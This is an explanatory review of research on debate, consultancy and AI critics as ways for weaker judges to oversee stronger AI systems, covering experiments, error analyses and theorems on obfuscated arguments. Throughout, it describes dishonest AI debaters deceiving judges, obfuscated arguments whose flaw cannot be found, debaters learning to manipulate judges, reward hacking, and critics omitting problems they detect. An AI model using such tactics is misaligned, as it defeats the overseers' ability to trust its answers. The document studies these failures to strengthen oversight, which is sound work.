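Michael and colleagues recruited mostly students from their university's debating team, who acted as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies.

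When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges who questioned it without an opposing debater were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human advisers defending the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. They made it more persuasive by having it draft 16 versions of each argument and using a preference model to pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds and had the same total word limit. The researchers collected 953 judgements on 47 questions from 21 people, whom they had trained and then selected for agreeing with one another and explaining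 their decisions well. They also tested language models as judges.

| Who argued | Who judged | Right without help | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

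The 10-point advantage in the first row depends on how often the adviser lies. If dishonest advisers deceived judges 40% of the time and overall accuracy was 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser was honest. At those rates, if the adviser defended the right answer in 86% of cases, judges would be as accurate as they were after a debate. Judges who knew the adviser was usually right might do even better.

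Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 mistaken human judgements to find out why the judges went wrong. In 74% of the mistakes after consultancy, the judge had failed to get important evidence out of a dishonest adviser who was withholding it. A debate gives the opponent a reason to produce that evidence. In 67% of the mistakes after debate, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, so better debaters might raise accuracy further.

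A tournament between 20 versions of the debaters supported this idea. The versions that won more often also had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer. A model judge was more accurate when two copies of a stronger version debated each other, and human judges were also more accurate when stronger models debated. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate, because selecting and revising arguments for persuasiveness helped advisers most when they defended the wrong answer.

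### Why some debates helped and others didn't

Letting the judge ask questions doesn't seem to explain the gains. Khan and colleagues found that people were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or just read a transcript. Judges could also ask questions in the GPT-4 debates, which had no advantage over consultancy.

Time limits are not a convincing explanation either. In pilot tests, Parrish and colleagues found that varying the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference, and the arguments still didn't help in their later experiment, which allowed five minutes. The judges' training may have mattered more, since Khan's team ran five weeks of practice before the final test.

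Debater skill made some difference, as the contrast between GPT-4 and the student debaters suggests, but verified quotations probably mattered most. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate, because dishonest debaters could make things up more easily. When they removed the arguments and kept the quotations, the judges became more accurate. Parrish's human judges also did best with extracts and no arguments, although the difference was small. In both cases, dishonest debaters may have used their arguments to explain away evidence that would otherwise have settled the question.

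In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues tested whether debaters need to answer each other. Their comparisons included double consultancy, in which a model judge reads a separate case for each answer. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one adviser, 82.2% with two separate advisers and 82.5% after a debate. On harder ones, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing a second side added between 5 and 9 percentage points, and rebuttals added less than 4. If the same holds for people, the usual comparison with a single adviser greatly overstates what rebuttals contribute.

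### Judges who already hold a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, for instance that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. From 650 candidates they recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics, so the judges already had opinions on the topic, which they would not have had about an obscure science-fiction story. Each judge rated a claim as true or false, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then rated the claim again. The AI advisers could cite reference sources. There were 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy.

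| Judges | Procedure | Right before | Right after | Average shift in confidence towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +15.3 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% | −12.6 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +14.6 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +6.9 |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics, though the second figure wasn't statistically significant. The advantage was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

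Judges' confidence was also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer became 20 points more confident in it after consultancy, compared with 10 points after debate.

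The published figures also let us work out what happened to right and wrong first verdicts:

| What the judge heard | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts given up |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 45% | 15% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 46% | 31% |
| Consultancy, adviser defending the right answer | 75% | 10% |
| Consultancy, adviser defending the wrong answer | 19% | 51% |

People who started out wrong were no more likely to correct themselves after a debate than after consultancy. The whole advantage of debate came from people who started out right and kept their answer. An honest adviser speaking alone corrected far more errors than a debate did, presumably because nobody defended the error. At these rates, consultancy would match debate if the adviser were honest about 70% of the time. By the accuracy formula from earlier, debate would stop helping judges whose first verdicts were right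 more than about 75% of the time.

Firmly held errors were the hardest to correct. Debate corrected 62% of wrong answers that people had given with low confidence, but only 33% of those they had given with high confidence. (For consultancy, the figures were 54% and 42%, and neither difference from debate was significant.)

Yet the experiment is a weaker test of entrenched beliefs than its recruitment suggests. Sceptics began only 2 to 4 points less accurate than mainstream judges, so a person's general view of COVID-19 was a poor guide to which claims they would get wrong. Someone who firmly supports masks could easily reject the true claim about cloth ones. Costello and colleagues' experiments with conspiracy believers are a better test of strong false beliefs, but the participants heard only one side.

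In a second study, Rahman and colleagues replaced the people with language models. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, almost the same as the human judges' 70.1%. When told to adopt the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other traits of one of the human judges, it was right after 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew those traits. Every kind of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The researchers also tested model judges on claims about climate change, which no human judge saw.

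The improvement doesn't seem to come from imitating people well. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. A model may also have learned the facts about a well-known disease in training. If so, its accuracy wouldn't measure how well it followed the arguments.

### A newer debater and no source text

Khan and colleagues warned that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a consistent story that the judge could not check. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people under roughly those conditions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4 Turbo, debated scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one debate, one side said that a European fusion reactor had set a record for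 sustained energy, and the other said that it had never sustained a reaction. Judges chose between the statements, read three short turns from each debater and chose again.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Carro's team concludes that debate improves people's judgement and consultancy doesn't, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. The groups were small, and the percentages imply 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. The debate group also started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may have come from people reconsidering unlucky guesses. It finished 9 points above the consultancy group, but the margin of error was about 15 points.

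Two other groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it, either with other people or with AI models. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is probably a better estimate of the effect. The discussions added little. Voting looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's separate answers and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65% of the time after the debates, up from 46% before them.

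So debate seems to help people somewhat even when they can't check the evidence. But 59% is far below the 88% that Khan's judges reached with genuine quotations from the story. The judges, questions and debaters all differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the quotations.

### An adviser who is usually right

People tend to consult AI systems that they know are right more often than not. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people in this situation. Each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and could talk to a language model before giving a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

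Always accepting the model's answer would have given 75% accuracy. People who read both arguments were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for those who didn't, but this difference wasn't significant in the planned analysis. The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. This helped when the model was wrong, but it was right on the other three-quarters of the questions, where doubting it had little benefit.

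Overall, participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong (about 38%). In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had caught it in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. People can therefore sometimes expose a model's errors by cross-examining it, but these participants didn't do so often enough to be more accurate than if they had simply trusted the model.

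More effort doesn't guarantee better judgement either. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let people check a model's long answers online, and gave some of them the model's guidance on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even wrong ones, and the guidance didn't help overall.

### Critics that point out flaws

A critic points out specific mistakes in a piece of work to the person judging it and, unlike a debater, doesn't have to defend an answer of its own. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers' measurements suggested that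 large models may detect problems that their critiques leave out.

McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They inserted bugs into programs and compared how many each kind of reviewer caught. Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to catch bugs, caught many more than the human contractors, who typically spent 50 minutes on a task. This was mainly because people working alone wrote fewer comments. Some also lacked the specialised knowledge needed for a task, and some tasks were hard. The contractors were typical of the people who checked ChatGPT's work, though they weren't the best programmers available.

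These results show that critics find errors, but a reviewer also has to reject the false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs contain a serious bug. A critic finds 80 of the bugs but also raises a plausible false objection to 20% of the 900 sound programs. A reviewer who accepts every objection will reject 80 faulty programs and 180 sound ones. Counting the inserted bugs that a critic finds doesn't measure how many sound programs are rejected. To measure that, researchers also need to give reviewers sound work and record their final decisions with and without the critic.

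The information a critic gives reviewers may matter as much as how many errors it finds. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in other AI systems' answers, which made them more accurate. But people relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only its search results and the evidence. As with the story extracts, people seem to have used the evidence better when the AI didn't also argue for a conclusion.

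The researchers at Google DeepMind also found that combining human and AI ratings, according to how confident the AI was, worked better than using either alone. This suggests that human review could cost less if reviewers concentrated on cases where the AI is unsure, although this would not catch mistakes the AI makes confidently.

### When the debaters are far stronger than the judge

The most encouraging evidence about stronger debaters is still the tournament by Khan and colleagues, in which more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. But those debaters were models that developers had trained to be honest, and such models may argue badly for falsehoods. Their main advantage over the judge was that they could read the story, whereas a debater that reasons far better than the judge might win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw nobody can identify.

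To find out whether the advantage lasts, researchers would need to widen the capability gap between debaters and judges in steps while keeping the questions and the type of judge the same. They could start with debaters about as capable as the judges and work up to the strongest models available, training each one to win from either side. GPT-4's performance showed that instructing a model to lie isn't enough. The questions should come from fields such as advanced mathematics or medicine, where specialists can establish the answer but the judges can't. Only some debates would include evidence that the judge can verify.

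At each step, separate groups of judges should see one of the following:

- the question alone
- the evidence from both sides, without arguments
- a separate case for each answer, with no replies
- a full debate
- a single adviser who chooses which answer to defend

The second and third groups would show whether the rebuttals themselves help. The last group would show whether debate beats trusting the model, which is the choice people face. If debate works at greater distances, honest debaters should win more often as both sides improve, and judges should still do better with the full debate than with the separate cases. If dishonest debaters start to catch up while judges remain just as confident, the method is failing in a way that users wouldn't notice.

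Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, it would need about 900 independent judgements in each group at every step. Michael and colleagues' whole experiment had 413. Even then, the results would cover only gaps no wider than those the researchers could create, so they would have to repeat the test as models improved.

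## When does a critic help a weaker model judge?

Debate experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker language model in place of the human judge. Experiments with model judges also matter in their own right, because developers may train a model on the verdicts of a less capable judge. In all of these experiments, the judge reads the critic's or opponent's argument before ruling. Some model judges become much more accurate with a critic, and others don't improve at all. The best predictor of improvement so far is whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

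### Weak judges in 2024

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran an early test of debate on nine sets of questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. For some questions, only the debaters could read an accompanying article, while for others, such as maths and logic problems, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

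Debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, on every kind of question, but the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers alone is a harder baseline to beat. When the article was hidden from the judges, debate beat that baseline for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 gained from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse after a debate than alone.

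Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen, which was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of question. Adding an opponent made judges much more likely to notice when that answer was wrong, but somewhat less accurate when it was right.

### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) went further by letting both speakers choose their positions. A strong model, the proposer, writes its own solution to a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Both then speak for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The critic is supposed to succeed by being correct, so it has no reason to attack a good solution. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution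 without a critic.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, and a computer could check whether each solution was right.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. The score starts from two shares. For wrong solutions, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are deserved, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. F1 combines them:

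$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for wrong solutions and right ones. If a judge approves all of 1,000 solutions and 750 are right, its accuracy is 75%. But its F1 is 0.86 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong approvals as a share of all verdicts (consultancy, debate) |
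|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 16.0%, 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 18.3%, 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 27.7%, 18.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 13.3%, 14.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 13.5%, 13.5% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. In those pairs, the critic mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. In the larger Qwen pair, about 26% of the solutions were wrong. The judge approved roughly 61% of these wrong solutions after consultancy and 33% after debate, while rejecting slightly under 5% of the right solutions in both cases. The judge therefore distinguished right solutions from wrong ones better after debate, and its accuracy was about 7 points higher, half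 the gain in macro-F1.

The size of the gain also depends on how badly the judge does without a critic. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a concrete failing case. When Elasky and colleagues removed those instructions for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's score after consultancy rose, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. They treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure. When they kept the original instructions but used the 122B model as the judge too, the gain was 3.3 points. With both changes it was 1.9 points, which wasn't significant. The score after debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout. They didn't repeat the logic puzzles with simpler instructions, so the gains on those may also be too high.

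Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain on programming tasks. When a second adviser wrote and defended its own solution, the larger Qwen judge showed no clear improvement and the smaller one got worse.

### What separated success from failure

A common argument for critics is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. That held in all five pairs, since every debater model was better at checking than at solving, so it can't explain why two pairs failed. Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions instead. The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They measured the first condition in macro-F1, but the error rates show the same pattern:

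| Debater and judge | Judge's errors, seeing only the solution | Critic's errors | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 10.7% | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.1% | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 21.9% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.7% | 67%, 53% |
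| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 20.3% | 82%, 31% |

In the two failed pairs, the critic made errors about as often as the judge or slightly more often. These judges also did less of their own checking after a critic's speeches, and the drop was even steeper when they saw the critic's initial stance without the speeches. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% of correct verdicts when it saw only the solution, but in 16% when it also saw the critic's initial stance. For the small Qwen judge, the figures were 61% and 25%.

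The evidence for the first condition is stronger than for the second. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so a judge who copied the critic without checking anything would have gained about as much. The gpt-oss judge checked far less with a critic present, but its error rate barely changed. The same two pairs also failed both conditions, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

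Checking would matter most with a deliberately misleading critic, which Elasky and colleagues didn't test. Even the critics they tested, which were meant to help, raised some false objections. The critic wrongly rejected a correct solution in less than 2% of cases on the logic puzzles but in 3% to 11% on the programming tasks, probably because a mistaken step-by-step reading of a program looks convincing to a judge that can't run it.

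The figures on checking also need some caution, because another model, Claude Opus, labelled the judges' explanations and no person has confirmed a sample of its labels. Each percentage is based on 51 to 89 verdicts. In the one gpt-oss debate that the paper prints in full, the critic's initial stance was just "DISAGREE", with no reasons. If that was typical, a judge who saw only the stance had no criticism to check.

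### Two examples, and what their transcripts show

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's shorter account of the same study, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, illustrates the two conditions with two programming tasks. The first is to construct a tree of $n$ points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. The sum is smallest for a star, in which all the other points hang directly from the root. The root's subtree then has $n$ points and the other $n-1$ subtrees have one each, so the sum is $2n-1$.

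The proposer's program rejected a requested sum $s$ as too small only when $s$ was less than $n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$. For $n=3$ and $s=3$, it should have answered "No". Instead it answered "Yes" and printed a tree with a sum of 5. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem and approved the program. After the debate, it tried $n=3$ and $s=3$ and found the error. Elasky and colleagues say the critic had pointed out the $2n-1$ bound and the judge had verified it.

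The transcript in the paper's appendix doesn't support that. The critic's official position was that the program was correct. While preparing its first speech, it worked out the bound and realised that the program might fail, but it defended the program anyway because its instructions prohibited changing position. The judge ruled that both the proposer and the critic were wrong. It may have taken the bound from the critic's reasoning, which remained in the transcript, or derived it independently.

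Much the same happened in a logic puzzle that the paper also presents as a success. The critic identified a second copy of the input in the proposed grid, dismissed this as a possible error and agreed with the solution. The judge went back to the duplicate and rejected the solution because none of the worked examples had one. In both cases, the critic helped the judge by mentioning a possible problem, even though the critic then dismissed it. A critic might therefore help more if it could report possible problems without having to defend a verdict.

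The second task, Elasky and colleagues' example of failure, is to find how many grid points someone must block to seal off everything within distance $n$ of the centre. They report that the program gave the wrong answer for $n=0$, the critic pointed this out, and the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that wasn't in the code.

But the code shown to the judge does contain that special case, and it handles $n=0$ correctly. The critic had described a different program, so the judge was right to reject its objection. The real error, which nobody mentioned, is that for $n=10$ the program prints 64, although 56 points are enough. The judge tested $n=10$ but listed 64 as the expected answer, apparently because it took the proposer's formula as correct. It did not check the formula, which the critic had also accepted.

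A judge can also make mistakes in its own checking. In another debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it over a supposed bug that the previous line of code prevented.

### Do later rounds add anything?

Elasky and colleagues also removed the speeches and left only the critic's initial stance. In the three successful pairs, 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same, and macro-F1 didn't measurably change. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit of a full debate, and for the Claude pair it cost about half as much.

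The speeches had more effect on the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. They moved it mostly in the proposer's favour, turning 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but its error rate fell by only 0.2 points.

Other studies mostly agree. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and report that Khan and colleagues found the same for questions about stories. Arnesen and colleagues found that replies added less than 4 points. This may be partly because models often respond poorly to replies. In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic traced a correct program but left out a step. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the faulty trace.

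Replies may still be useful in training. Debaters who know that an opponent will answer may learn to make fewer false claims, and judges' verdicts on existing models can't reveal that effect. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives some evidence that an extra turn helps. Reward hacking is when a model learns to get high scores from its judge without doing the task well, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers trained models with one speaker, with a second speaker who responds, and with a final reply from the first. When they deliberately weakened the judge, its verdicts stayed most reliable with the final reply and least reliable with one speaker. Accuracy on problems outside the training set followed the same order. With the final reply, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with two turns.

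Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to manipulate the judge.

### Judges too weak or too strong to benefit

Carro and colleagues, whose human judges gained from debate, also tested model judges on the same little-known scientific and technological developments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. By the earlier accuracy formula, a judge that starts at 85% must be nearly six times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one for debate to help. Panels of model judges didn't significantly improve accuracy, whether the judges discussed the question or voted separately.

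*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a cooperative alternative, in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step before the judge rules. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better than with a debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The researchers suggest that weak judges find an agreed conclusion easier to verify than a dispute between two sophisticated arguments. The weak judge might also just be accepting the agreed conclusion, which would do harm whenever both advisers made the same mistake. The comparison covers only one pair of advisers.

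These studies suggest that a judge can be too weak to use a critic or too strong to need one. Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B gained nothing from debate, perhaps because they couldn't follow or check the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing from copies of itself when it could see all the evidence, and a stronger Qwen judge gained much less than a weaker one. But GPT-5.2 improved despite a high starting score. The pattern is only rough because the studies cover few models and very different tasks, so developers would need to test each new pair of critic and judge.

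### Work without an answer key

Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic because a computer can check the answers, but they hope to use critics on work such as research proposals. They warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also measured only the judge's verdicts, so they can't say whether a model trained on those verdicts would improve.

The researchers had trouble even with answers that were supposed to be checkable. In an earlier experiment on a different set of programming tasks, debate appeared to raise the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions from 30% to 90%. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and unclear instructions, which made sound programs count as wrong. An automated check of all 1,140 tasks found problems in 57%. In pilot debates on maths, models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic who rightly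 attacked the reasoning would have been marked wrong. The researchers therefore plan to use maths problems graded step by step, and then long records of AI agents' work, where a critic might spot an undocumented change or an attempt to hide one.

Objections to research plans will probably be harder for a judge to check than objections to programs. A critic of a program can give a specific input for the judge to trace, but a judge may need to know the field to tell whether a confound in an experiment matters. Researchers could test this with plans that specialists have written in pairs, one sound and one with a serious flaw. For each plan, some judges would see a real or false objection, matched in length and detail, and others would see only the critic's verdict. If judges can check this kind of objection, real objections should lead them to reject more flawed plans, and false objections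 should lead them to reject few sound ones. If both kinds lead to about as many rejections, the critic is only making the judge more sceptical.

The experiment should also separate the two conditions that failed together in the code and logic study. Researchers could assign a much better critic to a judge that rarely checks, and a critic no better than the judge to one that checks carefully. If the first judge improves, a good critic is enough as long as it is honest. Researchers could then have the same critic argue for wrong verdicts in some cases to find out how much of the improvement depends on its honesty. Flaws that specialists plant may be easier to spot than natural ones, so some of the plans should be real ones whose flaws came to light only after someone had run the planned experiment.

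## What this means for oversight that relies on one agent exposing another's flaws

Developers hope to use critics and debates to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. These schemes rest on four assumptions, and most research on rebuttals tests only one or two of them.

| Assumption | Where researchers have tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer has a flaw that someone can find | Theory, and debates between people about physics problems | It fails for some long arguments |
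| The critic finds the flaw and reports it | AI critics of summaries and computer code | Critics find many planted flaws, but may leave out problems they detect |
| The judge recognises a real flaw | Retractions, fact-checks, mock trials and debates | Judges usually move the right way, but often not far enough |
| The judge rejects false criticism | Chatbots arguing for conspiracy theories, and challenges to LLM judges | Judges often accept it |

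Peer-review records don't test any of these assumptions properly, because nobody knows which scores were right.

The first three assumptions determine $c$, the share of wrong verdicts that a challenge corrects. Suppose that 90% of wrong verdicts rest on a flaw someone could find, the critic reports 80% of those flaws, and the judge accepts 75% of the reports. Then $c$ is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 54%. A critic that reported every one of those flaws would raise $c$ to only about 68%. The share of right verdicts that the judge gives up, $h$, depends on how often the critic raises false objections and how often the judge believes them.

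### What the theorems about debate assume

The formal case for debate begins with a theorem by Irving and colleagues. They model the judge as a computer program whose work is limited to a fixed power of the question's length (polynomial time). With one adviser, this judge can go beyond the questions it can solve alone and handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large Sudoku grid (the class NP).

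With two opposing advisers and enough turns, the judge can reach the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE, which is probably much larger. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. In a debate with one turn each, Alice wins if she can make a statement $x$ such that the judge $H$ sides with her on question $q$ whatever reply $y$ Bob gives:

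$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

The judge of a debate doesn't need to see every possible argument, just as a novice can tell who won a game of Go without understanding the moves. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. If both debaters always choose the strongest available reply, this one line of argument settles the question.

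The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake within its limits, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed the second assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, an honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the size of the problem. For example, a person could give feedback on an entire contract, however long, after reading a few sentences. They also extended the result to judges whose answers vary at random.

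The price is that the debaters must write out a complete argument in steps a person could check. For a large program, that means explaining how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be impossibly long even when the AI's own reasoning is short. (Other researchers are trying to do without the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient protocols with a single adviser.)

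### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debaters can avoid writing everything out by narrowing the dispute, as in the earlier example of counting primes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine a critic objecting to a large change to a program. The dispute narrows to one step that uses outside code, then to which version of that code the company runs. The judge can check the version without reading the rest of the program.

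The critic has to know which part of an argument is false. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is a prime number, and Bob knows from a quick test that it isn't. Alice splits her claim into two parts, that no number from 2 to 50 divides 8,051 and that no number from 51 to 89 does. (She can stop at 89 because 90 × 90 is more than 8,051.) Bob can find that 83 × 97 = 8,051 and attack the second part. If the number has 600 digits, a quick test can still show that it isn't prime, but neither debater may be able to find its factors. Bob then knows that one part of Alice's argument is false but can only guess which. If he attacks the true part, Alice can defend it successfully.

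This is an obfuscated argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano say they don't think the prime-number case would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. But in debates they ran between people, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Eventually the debater has many plausible claims to build on, but some are false and the debater doesn't know which.

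A long honest argument looks much like a long flawed one to a judge, because in both cases one debater says that a flaw is unlikely and the other insists that there must be one somewhere. Spot checks don't help much when a single error is fatal. If a 1,000-step argument has one such error, a judge who checks steps at random must check 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, checking 29 is enough to have the same chance of finding an error.

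Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this difference in their protocol, which lets the critic express doubt without locating the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits the argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge directly.

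Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly says whether his figure is too high or too low, and loses points if she gets this wrong. Before the last step, the protocol compares Bob's figure for a claim with what his figures for its parts imply. At the last step, it compares his figure with the human judgement.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a person then judges that subclaim, Alice gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, which averages zero. If all ten subclaims were true, she would gain 0.1 points every time. Alice therefore gains nothing on average from an obfuscated argument, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

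The same scoring can defeat a sound argument. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims, a dishonest Bob can cast serious doubt on it by slightly understating the probability of each. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for honest provers only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities can't change the conclusion's probability much. An argument is $\rho$-stable if changing each subclaim's probability by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the conclusion's probability by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, $\rho$ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies of a drug support the drug, and two-thirds of them do, $\rho$ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

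The 2025 protocol therefore does more for safety than for usefulness. It gives dishonest provers no reliable way to gain from obfuscation, but it also rejects true conclusions that depend on long, delicate chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a language that a computer can check, and use debate only for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

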